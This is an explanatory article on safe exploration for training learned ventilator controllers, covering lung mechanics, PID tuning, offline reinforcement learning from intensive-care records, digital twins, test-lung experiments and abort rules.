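# Safe exploration when collecting training data for learned controllers of medical devices such as ventilators

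## Why a learned ventilator controller needs risky data

Safe exploration means trying actions to learn from them while keeping the risk of harm during learning within a stated bound. In medicine, the need for it arises with devices that continuously act on the body and adjust themselves. Such a device contains a controller, the rule that turns measurements into commands. To learn a better controller from data, engineers need to know how the device and the body respond to commands that the present controller would not give, and some of those commands can injure the patient.

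Mechanical ventilators push gas into the lungs of people who cannot breathe adequately for themselves. In *Machine Learning for Mechanical Ventilation Control*, Suo, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), from Google and Princeton University, trained a neural network to run one. They used a test lung in place of a patient. This is a mechanical lung with adjustable stiffness and airway resistance.

### How the ventilator delivers a breath

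The study concerns pressure-controlled ventilation of a fully sedated patient, who makes no breathing effort. *PVP1—The People's Ventilator Project* (LaChance, Schottdorf and colleagues, 2022) describes the open-source machine. Its inlet valve lets pressurised gas flow towards the lung and can open to any degree. Its outlet valve lets gas out and is either open or shut. A clinician prescribes a target waveform for airway pressure. The pressure rises to the peak inspiratory pressure (PIP) while the patient breathes in and holds there. It then drops to the positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP), which keeps the lung from collapsing at the end of breathing out. Both are measured in cmH2O, the pressure under a centimetre of water.

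How much gas enters at a given pressure depends on two properties of the patient. Compliance, C, is the volume the lung gains per unit of pressure; a stiff lung has a low C. Resistance, R, is the pressure needed per unit of flow through the airways. If the lung behaves like a single balloon at the end of a single tube, then

pressure above PEEP = volume / C + R × flow

where volume means the gas added since the start of the breath. One term stretches the balloon and the other drives gas down the tube.

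LaChance and colleagues tested their machine with C = 20 mL/cmH2O, R = 20 cmH2O per litre per second, PIP = 30 cmH2O and PEEP = 5 cmH2O. Suppose the pressure jumps to PIP at once (the real machine took up to 300 milliseconds) and the ventilator holds it there, 25 cmH2O above PEEP. At first the lung has gained no volume, so all of that extra pressure drives flow, at 25 / 20 = 1.25 litres per second. As the lung fills, the pressure inside it rises and the flow falls exponentially with a time constant of R × C, as *The effects of pressure- versus volume-controlled ventilation on ventilator work of breathing* sets out. Here R × C is 0.4 seconds.

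| Time (s) | Flow (L/s) | Volume added (mL) | Volume / C (cmH2O) | R × flow (cmH2O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 316 | 15.8 | 9.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 459 | 22.9 | 2.1 |
| Eventually | 0 | 500 | 25 | 0 |

The same 25 cmH2O would deliver a very different volume to another lung. *Continuous estimation of respiratory system compliance and airway resistance during pressure-controlled ventilation* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) sets a lung simulator to C = 60 and R = 5 to represent a healthy adult of 65 to 70 kg. By the same arithmetic, that lung would take in 1,500 mL, three times as much. Volumes also vary widely among real patients. *Unraveling the Links Between the Initiation of Ventilation and Brain Injury* describes trials in which preterm infants, all at a PIP of 30, received volumes from zero to more than 30 mL per kilogram of body weight.

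The equation is also approximate. In a patient with a breathing tube, resistance grows with flow. *Continuous monitoring of endotracheal tube obstructions using naturally occurring pressure and flow* uses R = k(1 + 4 × flow), with flow in litres per second. By that formula, the resistance at the start of the worked breath would be about four times its value one second later. A patient who starts to breathe also adds pressure that the ventilator does not control.

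### The PID rule and its faults

Most ventilators track the waveform with a PID controller, a feedback rule with three parts. Let e be the error, here the target pressure minus the measured pressure. (Suo and colleagues subtract the other way round, which only flips the signs.) At each time step the valve command is

command = P × (present error) + I × (sum of past errors) + D × (change in error since the last step)

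where P, I and D are fixed numbers that somebody has to tune. A PI controller leaves out the last term.

The proportional part responds strongly when the pressure is far from the target and weakly when it is close. On its own it tends to leave the pressure below the target, because it commands no flow at zero error, while the lung in the table still needs 0.46 litres per second at 0.4 seconds to hold the airway at its target. The accumulated part commands that flow, but it builds up slowly and is still large when the pressure reaches the target, so the pressure can overshoot.

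Delay makes this worse. Pressure takes time to travel through the tubing and the software adds its own lag, so a controller with a large P still has the valve wide open as the pressure passes the target. It then shuts the valve, the pressure drops below the target, and the cycle repeats, which engineers call ringing. *Machine Learning for Mechanical Ventilation Control* (Suo and Hazan, 2022), a shorter account of the same study, reports that too much P causes ringing, while a dominant I raises the pressure too slowly. The best tuning also depends on the lung. In Suo and colleagues' search, the best controller for R = 5 and C = 10 had P = 10 and I = 0.2, while for R = 20 and C = 20 it had P = 5 and I = 10.

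### Two tasks under one name

Tracking a waveform requires many decisions a second. Suo and colleagues ran 300 time steps in about nine seconds, or roughly 33 decisions a second. "Ventilator control" can also mean the much slower task of choosing the PIP, the PEEP, the breathing rate and other settings, which clinicians revisit over minutes or hours. *Advanced modes of mechanical ventilation and optimal targeting schemes* (van der Staay and Chatburn, 2018) reviews ventilators that automate part of that choice. They compute the breathing pattern that minimises a chosen quantity, and the fast controller then uses that pattern as its target. For example, minimising the power spent on stretching the lung leads to breaths of about 4.4 mL/kg in a normal lung. Earlier work on using machine learning to wean patients off ventilators also addresses the slow task.

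A controller can do the fast task perfectly and still harm the patient if the target waveform is a bad one. Tingay, Fatmous and colleagues (2024), in *Speed of lung inflation at birth influences the initiation of lung injury*, ventilated preterm lambs with gas flows of 4–6 or 8–10 litres per minute. Delivered volumes and gas exchange did not differ, but the lambs on the faster flow had more lung injury. So a quick rise to the target, which counts as good tracking, is not always good for the lung. What follows concerns the fast task unless stated otherwise.

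### Learning by trial

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to control something by acting on it and observing what happens. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) gives the standard vocabulary. At each step, the system is in some state, the program takes an action, and it receives a reward, a number that scores the result. A policy, or controller, is a rule for choosing actions from states. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards, usually with later ones counting for less. A constraint is a further condition that the policy must meet regardless of its return, such as an upper limit on some expected harm.

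For a ventilator, the action is the valve command, and a natural reward is the negative of the gap between measured and target pressure. Nobody can observe the full state of the lung, so Suo and colleagues approximated it with the last few pressures and commands.

Exploration means taking actions that do not currently look best to learn what they do. The simplest method, ε-greedy, picks the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. García and Fernández object that most exploration methods do not account for risk, and that random choices can cause damage or injury.

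### What recordings leave out

An ordinary ventilator can produce any number of recordings at no extra risk. But its fixed controller always gives the same command in the same situation, so the recordings don't show what a different command would have done.

A made-up example shows how bad this can be. Take a controller with P = 1, I = D = 0 and a constant target of 30, so that the command u is always 30 − p, where p is the present pressure. An engineer fits a model to the recordings and finds two candidates:

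- next pressure = 0.7p + 0.1u + 9
- next pressure = 0.9p + 0.3u + 3

Substituting u = 30 − p into either model gives 0.6p + 12. Both models therefore fit every recorded step equally well, and a thousand more hours of the same breathing would not distinguish them. But if the command is 10 higher than the controller's choice, one model predicts an extra 1 cmH2O at the next step and the other predicts an extra 3 cmH2O.

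Real recordings are more informative than this. Clinicians change the target, which would help tell these two models apart, and a PID controller with an accumulated term gives more varied commands. But those commands stay close to the controller's usual behavior, and training a better controller means searching for commands outside that range, where the model has the least data. Suo and colleagues wanted their learned simulator, a model that predicts the next pressure from past pressures and commands, to be accurate in a fairly wide region around the best possible command sequence. PID does not produce that sequence, so they added bounded random changes to the commands of a safe PID controller.

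### How quickly a breath can injure

Trying every possible command could be unsafe. The valve in LaChance and colleagues' machine is specified for flows of up to 100 litres per minute. A random command that opens it fully for one 30-millisecond step lets in at most 50 mL, which raises the pressure in the lung of the worked breath by only 2.5 cmH2O. If the valve stays open for half a second at that flow, the lung takes in about 830 mL and its internal pressure climbs 42 cmH2O above PEEP, unless an alarm or safety valve cuts in. Brief deviations reveal little about a system with delays, so the most informative deviations tend to be the longer ones, which can also over-inflate the lung.

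On a test lung, a mistake can break equipment and perhaps hurt the operator. In animals, it can injure the lungs. *Ventilator-induced lung injury* (de Prost, Ricard and colleagues, 2011) reports that rats ventilated at a peak pressure of 45 cmH2O had fluid leaking into their lungs after five minutes. Volume mattered more than pressure. When experimenters strapped the rats' chests so that the same pressure delivered only small breaths, the leak did not appear. This is a problem for a controller that measures only pressure, because the volume delivered at a given pressure depends on the lung.

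These were extreme settings in healthy rats, so they do not establish how many bad breaths a person can safely receive. Some evidence suggests that patients have less margin. In rats, very large breaths combined with a toxin that mildly damaged the lungs caused much more injury than the sum of their separate effects. In acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure, less of the lung holds air, so a breath of unchanged size disproportionately strains the part that still does, according to *Physiology-guided personalized mechanical ventilation to prevent ventilator-induced lung injury*. *Pressure- versus volume-limited sustained inflations at resuscitation of premature newborn lambs* reports that even a few high-volume breaths triggered inflammation in preterm lambs. The best human evidence concerns sustained settings rather than single breaths. In a large ARDS trial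 that de Prost and colleagues cite, breaths of 6 mL/kg instead of 12 mL/kg cut mortality by 22%.

The task is to learn enough about a system's response to train a better controller, while keeping the risk within a stated limit even though nobody fully knows that response. The problem is partly circular because the data that would show which commands are safe does not exist until somebody has tried them.

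### Safety during learning and safety afterwards

The phrase "safe exploration" goes back at least to *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* by Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), who had industrial plants in mind and tested their method on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. They call a step fatal if its reward falls below a set threshold, and a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee to avoid a fatal step from there, even if the current reward is high. In their simulation, more fuel gives more power but also makes a damaging vibration grow, and the controller can change the fuel only a little at a time. With fuel at 0.9 and vibration at 3, the reward is 2.9, far above the threshold of −1. Even if the controller then cuts the fuel as fast as the rules allow, the reward falls to −3.6 on the third step, so a limit on present readings alone would not have caught the danger.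 Their remedy was a backup policy that leads the system back to safe states, and they noted that an existing plant's ordinary controller can often serve as one.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) argue in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that standard exploration methods assume the learner can always get back from wherever it ends up, but most physical systems would break first. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) takes an approach similar to the ventilator study's. It adds a little noise to a baseline controller with evidence of acceptable behaviour, and returns to that controller when risk appears. Other work seeks formal guarantees. Recent papers, such as *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), still use the term "safe exploration".

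Safe exploration concerns harm while the controller is learning, which is a separate matter from whether the finished controller is safe. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the field has traditionally judged the final policy and overlooked its behaviour during training. A cautious experiment can harm nobody but yield too little data to train a decent controller. Reckless exploration on a test lung can produce a good controller even if it breaks the test lung along the way.

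The risks of collecting data and of running a learned controller overlap when a half-trained policy gathers its own data on the real system. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this case. In the ventilator work, Suo and Hazan avoided it by training the neural network entirely inside the learned simulator, where a dangerous command causes no physical harm. Physical risk remained when the group collected the data and when it first ran the trained controller on the machine. Collecting the data without incident is little evidence that the first run will be safe, because the trained controller may give commands that nobody tried during collection.

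## Deciding whether to use records, simulation or a physical test system

Engineers can sometimes learn how a lung responds to unusual ventilator commands without trying them on a patient. They can study hospitals' records from years of ventilating patients, simulate the lung using physiologists' equations, or test the commands on a mechanical lung. The safer sources leave out more of how a patient's lung behaves.

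| Source | What it can show | What it leaves out | What a bad command can harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | How patients fared under the settings clinicians chose | Settings clinicians avoided, and many of their reasons | Nothing |
| Physics-based simulation | The result of any command, if the equations hold | Whatever the equations omit | Nothing |
| Test lung | How real valves, tubing and delays behave | Breathing effort, coughing, gas exchange, injury | Equipment, perhaps the operator |
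| Living subjects | How a whole body responds | Commands too dangerous to try | The subject |

### Learning from hospital records

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a control policy from existing records without trying new actions. Researchers have mostly applied it to the slow task of choosing ventilator settings, because intensive-care databases store settings, vital signs, laboratory results and deaths.

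*Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (Peine, Hallawa and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example, VentAI. The researchers trained it on 11,943 episodes of ventilation from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. They divided the first 72 hours of each episode into four-hour steps and used 44 recorded features to assign the patient to one of 650 states at each step. VentAI then chose one of seven ranges for each of three settings (breath volume, PEEP and the fraction of oxygen in the gas), which gives 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 possible actions. The reward for an episode was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 otherwise.

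VentAI used Q-learning, which estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Each recorded step moves the estimate a little:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + η × [r + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, γ discounts later rewards, and η sets how far one record moves the estimate. VentAI's policy had an estimated return of 83.3, compared with 51.1 for the clinicians. It chose breaths of 5–7.5 mL/kg about three times as often as they did. Peine and colleagues expect a smaller gap on newer data, because clinicians have since moved towards smaller breaths.

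Peine and colleagues describe two patients who died, and report estimated rewards of +96 and +98 for the settings VentAI would have chosen. Nobody can check these estimates, because neither patient received those settings.

The formula also tends to overestimate Q, because it takes the highest value in the next state, and the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Estimates are noisiest for actions with few records, so the program tends to overvalue those settings. *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with DeepVent, which uses conservative Q-learning. This method adds a penalty that lowers the estimates for all actions and raises those for recorded actions. The two effects roughly cancel for common actions, so rare and absent ones end up with low values.

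On a scale where 1 is the maximum, DeepVent's estimated return was 0.743 and the physicians' was 0.502. Kondrup and colleagues also trained a Q-learning program on the same records without the penalty. Its estimated returns rose above the possible maximum of 1, and it often recommended breaths above 15 mL/kg, which clinicians rarely give. The penalty prevents some bad recommendations, but Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, cautions that such conservatism describes a program's statistical behaviour and does not certify that it is clinically safe.

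### Why records cannot score an action nobody took

Peine and colleagues scored VentAI by weighted importance sampling. This method reuses the outcomes of real patients but counts some patients more heavily than others. A patient's weight is the product, over all time steps, of

(probability that the new policy takes the recorded action) / (probability that clinicians take it)

so patients whose treatment resembled the new policy count for more. Suppose that a policy always picks one action, and that clinicians pick the same one half the time. Over 18 four-hour steps, the chance of complete agreement is 1 in 2¹⁸, or about 1 in 262,000. VentAI's test set had 2,443 episodes. Evaluators can soften the policy so that partial matches count, but the score may still depend on a handful of patients. If clinicians never took the action at all, there is no patient to reweight.

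Kondrup and colleagues used a different method, fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model on the records to predict a policy's return. The model gives a prediction for any action, but for an action missing from the records, that prediction is an extrapolation with nothing to check it against. *DOLCE* (2025) notes that in off-policy evaluation generally, the data contain no information about rewards in regions they don't cover.

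Such gaps are normal. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) gives several reasons: records cannot cover every value of a continuous setting, patients vary too much for every kind of patient to have received every treatment, and ethics, cost or oversight can keep a treatment out of the data altogether.

*IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how large the gaps in the records are. It combined three databases covering 12,572 patients and about 1.25 million hours of ventilation in Europe and the United States. Clinicians divided six ventilator settings into ranges, which gave 26,880 possible combinations. Only 1,870 of these, about 7%, occurred in the data. In the version of the system that chooses among these combinations, the policy was allowed to use only those 1,870. Many of the others are absent for good reason. A very small breath with very little oxygen,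 for example, could deprive the organs of oxygen. Some may be harmless or even better than usual care, but no one can tell which from the records.

In the same study, policies that departed further from the records had higher estimated returns, but less recorded data supported those estimates. Yousuf and colleagues measured closeness as the average log-likelihood of a policy's actions under a model of the recorded actions, so a lower number means a larger departure. Their rewards combined time off the ventilator with measures such as blood oxygen. The clinicians' estimated return was −8.83. The policy closest to the records, with a log-likelihood of −0.38, had an estimated return of −6.90. Two others, with log-likelihoods of −28.5 and −38.1, had estimated returns of −5.42 and −3.02. Yousuf and colleagues warn that fitted Q-evaluation can overestimate values when a policy departs far from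 the records, and they think clinicians are most likely to adopt the closest policy.

Yousuf and colleagues also found that a policy can't be shown to be safe just by plotting how often it chooses each range of breath volume, which is a common argument. The same volume can be ordinary for one patient and very unusual for another. Kondrup and colleagues had relied partly on such a plot to argue that DeepVent was safe. Yousuf and colleagues made a similar plot, and their policies looked much like the clinicians. But when they took the patient's state and the other settings into account, the log-likelihood for breath volume was −11.8 for the policy closest to the clinicians and −167.8 for the furthest.

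Estimates from records can be wrong even for common actions. If clinicians give high PEEP mainly to the sickest patients, high PEEP will be associated with death in the records even if it helps. Statistical corrections work only if the records contain whatever the clinicians were reacting to. Random perturbations during exploration avoid this problem because they don't depend on the patient's condition.

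### What resampling does to cause and effect

VentAI and DeepVent both grouped irregular hospital records into four-hour steps. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) examined this practice in insulin dosing rather than ventilation. In intensive-care records, clinicians responded to a high glucose reading by increasing insulin after a median of 14 minutes. When the researchers averaged the data into intervals of one to four hours, more than 70% of these readings fell in the same interval as the response. The usual method pairs each action with measurements from the previous interval, so a reading in the same interval as the dose it prompted appears to come after the dose, as if the dose had caused it.

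They then ran a trial on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, in which a competent but imperfect controller generated the records. They trained three offline algorithms on the original records and on resampled copies, then ran the resulting policies in the simulator. Every policy trained on four-hour steps did worse than the controller that had generated the data, and some did up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timing. Fitted Q-evaluation on the resampled records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved, whereas its predictions with the original timing were fairly accurate.

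The effect may differ in size for ventilators. The simulated decisions came at random times, whereas clinicians act sooner when a patient gets worse, and the simulator tracked far fewer measurements than a hospital does. But cause and effect can be reversed wherever clinicians respond faster than the time step, and they often respond to falling oxygen within minutes. Few researchers would have noticed the reversal, since 45 of the 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning that Frost and colleagues reviewed relied entirely on retrospective evaluation, and only three included a prospective trial in people.

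### Checking a policy on digital twins

A digital twin is a computer model meant to respond as a particular patient would. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used 98 digital twins to check policies trained on records. The training data covered 11,585 patients and 994,080 hours of pressure-controlled ventilation, in two-hour steps. Their own policy, T-CQL, uses the patient's recent history and weights the conservative penalty by α₀ × exp(β × u), where u measures the model's uncertainty and α₀ and β are constants, so unfamiliar actions are penalized more heavily in unfamiliar states.

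The twins simulate the lungs, the circulation and gas exchange between them. A policy met the safety limits if it kept blood oxygen pressure at or above 60 mmHg, blood carbon dioxide pressure at or below 60 mmHg, and PIP at or below 35 cmH2O. Batch-constrained Q-learning, one of the comparison methods, restricts a policy to actions similar to those in the data.

| Policy | Score from records | Safety limits met on twins |
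|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 0.63 | 41.8% |
| DeepVent | 0.79 | 34.7% |
| T-CQL | 0.87 | 48.0% |

A hospital that used only the records would have preferred DeepVent to its own clinicians, but DeepVent did worse than the clinicians on the digital twins. T-CQL came first on both measures, but its lead on the twins was small. The percentages match whole counts out of 98, which suggests that T-CQL met the limits on 47 twins and the clinicians on 43. Every policy met the limits on fewer than half of the twins.

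Results from the twins aren't conclusive either. Yu and colleagues created the twins by drawing starting conditions, such as compliance and resistance, from ranges calibrated on patients at a hospital in Aachen. Researchers have validated the underlying simulator in several studies, but patient data can validate it only for settings that patients received. The disagreement between the two scores is good evidence that at least one is unreliable, but it doesn't prove that the twins are right.

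None of these records would help much with the fast task of tracking a pressure waveform, because they describe the settings that a clinician chose and not the valve commands that carried them out. Even the one-hour steps that Yousuf and colleagues used each span about 120,000 decisions of a controller that acts 33 times a second.

### What physics-based simulation gets wrong

A simulator can run ventilator settings that nobody would try on a patient. In *Optimal Control of Mechanical Ventilators with Learned Respiratory Dynamics*, Ward, Asmar and colleagues (2024) gathered training data from 100 simulated ARDS patients in Pulse, an open-source physiology simulator. They chose settings at random every 30 minutes for 48 simulated hours, including oxygen levels from 0 to 100% and rates from 1 to 30 breaths a minute. Gas with no oxygen would kill a real patient within minutes. In Pulse, 200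 such runs took some computing time and produced 19,000 examples of how a patient's state changes after an action.

Ward and colleagues also used Pulse to look two hours ahead and pick the most promising settings. This method scored slightly higher than a standard clinical protocol, but the scores also came from Pulse, so any error in its equations affected the planning and the test in the same way. The researchers acknowledge that Pulse may not fully capture how a specific patient responds.

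Fitting the equations to each patient can help. *Virtual patients for mechanical ventilation* (2021) reports that models fitted to ventilator data from 32 patients accurately predicted the response to PEEP changes of up to 12 cmH2O. The diabetes simulator that Frost and colleagues adapted is accepted by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in place of animal studies before human trials. Simulation can therefore replace some experiments when its accuracy is well established for the question being studied.

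The fast task is harder for physics models because small errors in timing matter. Suo and colleagues describe a simple one that treats the lung as a balloon:

- next volume = present volume + flow × time step
- flow = (supply pressure − lung pressure) / valve resistance
- lung pressure = p₀ + (1 − (r₀/r)⁶) / (r × r₀²)

Here r is the balloon's radius, and p₀ and r₀ are constants that depend on the lung and ventilator. This is the usual balloon equation. Suo and colleagues print the ratio as r/r₀, which would make the pressure fall from the start as the balloon fills. Even the usual equation gives a pressure curve with the wrong shape for a lung. The pressure peaks when the volume reaches √7 (about 2.6) times its unstretched value and then falls, much as a party balloon gets easier to blow up after the first few puffs. A real lung gets stiffer as it nears full, so the model is least trustworthy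 where over-inflation begins.

Suo and colleagues list three sources of error in physics models of this kind:

- **Idealised physics.** The equations simplify turbulence, treat the gas as incompressible, and assume that parts of the lung and ventilator respond in straight-line proportion.
- **Delay and missing measurements.** The equations change pressure and volume everywhere at once. They leave out the tubing and software delays that contribute to ringing, and the further lag that the lung's elasticity adds to the pressure reading.
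- **Too few ways for patients to differ.** Two constants cannot represent all the differences between lungs. A model with more constants could, but a clinician's measurements might not be enough to determine them.

Suo and colleagues also cite a 2021 comparison by Nimra Nadeem, in which the errors of several physics models were about ten times those achievable with a data-driven model. This is a strong reason to use data to predict ordinary breaths, but a weaker guide to extreme commands. Outside the range of its data, a data-driven model loses its advantage and may predict something physically absurd, whereas a physics model at least accounts for how much gas has gone in. Suo and colleagues chose to train a learned simulator, which required recordings from a physical system.

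### The People's Ventilator and the test lung

Suo and colleagues used PVP1, the open-source People's Ventilator, because researchers cannot modify a commercial ventilator's controller or assess it separately from the hardware. According to LaChance and colleagues, one person can build PVP1 in about 24 working hours for $1,700, and anyone can replace its control software. They ran it for more than 70,000 breaths over three days without a failure. PVP1 is not a licensed medical device.

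The ventilator pushed air into a QuickLung, an adult test lung made by the company IngMar Medical. An operator sets its compliance and resistance by hand, with three choices for each, as an international standard for ventilators specifies. (LaChance and colleagues give the lowest compliance as 5, where Suo and colleagues give 10.) Multiplying R by C gives the time constant of each of the nine settings, in seconds:

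| | C = 10 mL/cmH2O | C = 20 | C = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 5 cmH2O/L/s | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| R = 20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| R = 50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

A lung held at constant airway pressure is about 95% full after three time constants. The fastest setting reaches that level in 0.15 seconds, or about five controller decisions. The slowest would need 7.5 seconds, far longer than a normal inhalation. Two settings share a time constant of 1.0 second, but at the same pressure one eventually takes in 2.5 times as much gas as the other. The nine settings therefore cover a wide range of mechanical behaviour, though with large gaps.

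A physical test lung cannot run faster than real time. At the pace of LaChance and colleagues' endurance test, one machine delivers about 23,000 breaths a day. Suo and colleagues built a rack of ten ventilators, each with its own test lung, which could deliver about 230,000 a day at that pace. Four air compressors and two control servers supported the rack, and abort rules stopped any run that became unsafe. The group recalibrated every ventilator after each run. Without proper calibration, PVP1's pressure readings can be off by a few cmH2O, and a model trained on pooled data could fit sensor drift as if it were a difference between lungs.

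The rack supplies the delays, valve behaviour and turbulence that the equations lack. But a test lung is a passive object, and several things that matter in a patient are missing:

- **Breathing effort and coughing.** LaChance and colleagues imitated the start of a patient's breath by briefly opening the test lung, which made the pressure drop. This tests whether the ventilator notices the breath. It does not reproduce a patient who pulls with or against the machine throughout the breath, and Suo and colleagues list spontaneous breathing and coughing as unsolved.
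- **Gas exchange.** A test lung has no blood, so it cannot show whether a breathing pattern delivers enough oxygen or removes enough carbon dioxide.
- **Change over time.** Compliance and resistance stay where the operator puts them. A patient's can change within minutes if mucus blocks an airway, or over days as the disease improves or worsens.
- **Injury.** A test lung either survives an excessive breath or breaks. A living lung can be injured and become stiffer, so that exploration alters the very response it is trying to measure.

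An adult test lung also cannot represent a newborn's lungs. Tests on it cannot establish how to ventilate through a mask, where the controller cannot easily distinguish lung pressure from mask pressure.

### When trying new commands is justified

Anyone proposing exploration should first ask whether the missing data would change the controller. In the made-up example of two models that fitted the same recordings, the target pressure was 30. If the present pressure is 25, the existing controller gives a command of 5, and both models predict a pressure of 27 at the next step. Suppose an engineer instead wants to reach 30 in one step. That takes a command of 35 according to the model with the weaker response to commands, but only 15 according to the model with the stronger response. If the stronger model is right and the engineer sends 35, the pressure jumps to 36, which could harm a patient.

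This suggests a rule with four steps:

1. Fit several models that agree with all the existing data, and design a controller with each. If one controller performs acceptably under every model, more exploration is unnecessary for that purpose.
2. If no such controller exists, look for an answer in records and simulation. Use records only if clinicians took the relevant actions in comparable patients, and if the records preserve the timing and the main reasons. Use a simulator only if somebody has checked it against measurements close to the commands in question.
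3. If the disagreement concerns valves, tubing, delays or the passive mechanics of the lung, explore on a test lung.
4. Explore on a living subject only if the answer depends on something that a test lung lacks, if the test-lung work is complete, and if the team can bound the harm from each trial and stop before it becomes irreversible.

By this rule, Suo and colleagues were right to explore on a test lung. They wanted to know how a ventilator and a passive lung respond to valve commands, which hospital databases do not record and physics models predicted poorly. They would not have been justified in collecting the same data on patients, because most of what they needed was mechanical and could be measured on a test lung.

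The evidence required in the last step should also depend on the action. Zhao argues that more immediate and irreversible actions should require more evidence. A program that suggests a new PEEP leaves a clinician time to refuse, while a controller that moves the valve itself does not. Zhao recommends moving from replay and simulation to validation at other sites, then to silent deployment, limited decision support and controlled trials, as the risk permits.

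In a silent deployment, the new controller computes commands from a real patient's measurements while the existing controller runs the ventilator. This is an easy way to measure how often the new controller would leave the explored range. It cannot show how the patient would respond to the new controller's commands, because they never reach the valves.

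## Setting physical limits and abort rules

Before a team tries unusual commands on a test lung, it has to set abort rules, which are conditions that end a run and put the device in a safe state. To write a rule, engineers start from a hazard, find a measurement that reveals it, and choose the value at which the run must end.

The first version of the paper by Suo and colleagues gives numbers for four abort rules, which they call software overrides. When any of them trips, the software closes the inlet valve, opens the outlet valve and ends the run.

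| Hazard | Measurement | Limit in the ventilator study | How it could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess pressure | Airway pressure | Above 70 cmH2O | The sensor reads too low |
| Excess volume | Flow, added up over time | Above 1.2 litres | The flow reading comes too late |
| Lung collapse or disconnected tubing | Airway pressure | Below the PEEP of 5 cmH2O for more than 300 ms | A partial leak leaves some pressure |
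| Delayed software | Time between samples | Average above 40 ms over 300 ms | The program stops altogether |
| Sensor drift | Reading at a known pressure | No override; recalibration after each run | The sensor drifts during a run |

The low-pressure rule works because of how the machine maintains PEEP. According to PVP's *Components*, a page of the ventilator's documentation, a spring-loaded valve on the outlet side closes once the pressure falls to the chosen level. If the pressure stays below that level, gas must be escaping somewhere else, most likely through a loose tube. The 300 ms wait keeps a momentary dip from ending the run. It adds little risk because an empty test lung is not in danger, but a similar wait on the high-pressure rule would be much riskier.

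But placing the low-pressure limit exactly at PEEP leaves no room for sensor error. If the sensor drifts down by 1 cmH2O, a normal exhalation can trip the rule. If it drifts up by 3 cmH2O, the true pressure can fall to 2 cmH2O before the rule trips. The recalibration after each run therefore protected the abort rules as well as the data.

The software rule can also miss a single long delay. Suppose one interval lasts 90 ms and the other seven in the window last the usual 30 ms each. The average is 300 / 8 = 37.5 ms, so the rule does not trip, even though the controller had no new reading for three times the normal period. A limit on the longest single interval would catch this.

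### How the pressure and volume limits interact

The pressure and volume limits protect different lungs. Starting from a PEEP of 5, a lung with C = 10 mL/cmH2O reaches 70 cmH2O after taking in 65 × 10 = 650 mL, so the pressure limit comes first. With C = 50, it would need 3.25 litres to reach 70. The volume limit stops that breath at 1.2 litres, when the pressure inside the lung is only 5 + 1,200/50 = 29 cmH2O. The two limits coincide at a compliance of about 18.5. (Airway pressure also includes the pressure that drives the flow, so the pressure limit trips somewhat earlier when gas is moving fast.)

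A volume limit alone would miss dangerous pressure in a stiff lung, because pressure can rise while volume falls. In *Development and performance evaluation of a solenoid valve assisted low-cost ventilator*, Shyu, Bliss and colleagues (2024) ran a constant-flow machine on a lung simulator without changing its flow or timing. As they reduced compliance from 100 to 10, the volume fell from 547 to 430 mL, but the peak pressure rose from 15 to 54 cmH2O.

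The volume rule is weaker than it looks because the PVP ventilator's only standard flow sensor is on the outlet side, where it measures gas leaving the lung. Unless Suo and colleagues added a sensor on the inlet side, their software could have detected an oversized breath only as the lung emptied, too late to stop that breath but in time to prevent the next one.

The pressure rule has a different weakness, because its limit of about 70 cmH2O is also roughly where the pressure sensor's range ends. If the sensor's output levels off there, the software may never receive a reading above the limit, however high the true pressure is. The only working protection may then be the ventilator's mechanical relief valve, which starts to open at about the same pressure (1 PSI) and vents gas into the room.

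A lower software limit would have fixed this with little drawback. Suo and colleagues tested controllers at target pressures of up to 35 cmH2O. A limit of 50 cmH2O would have left 15 cmH2O for overshoot and another 20 before the relief valve opened.

### Why the layers must fail independently

A ventilator used for exploration can have three layers of protection against too much gas. The software can clip each command, reducing any value above a maximum before sending it to the valve. This limits how quickly gas enters, but not for how long. An abort rule ends a run once the pressure or volume exceeds a set limit. A relief valve limits the pressure even if the software is wrong.

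Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three layers fails 1% of the times it is needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But if the clip and the abort rule always fail together, all three fail one time in ten thousand, because the extra software layer adds no protection.

PVP1's software layers share a weak point. PVP's *Electronics* describes how a single Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, runs the screen, alarms, sensor readings and valve commands. If it freezes, the controller, the clip and all four overrides can stop at the same time. This includes the rule about delayed software, which runs on the same computer and so can detect a slow program but not one that has stopped.

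If the power fails, both valves default to a safe position, with the inlet closed and the outlet open. But if the computer freezes, the electronics may keep sending the last command. Engineers usually handle this with a watchdog, a separate circuit that cuts power to the valves if the program stops signalling that it is running.

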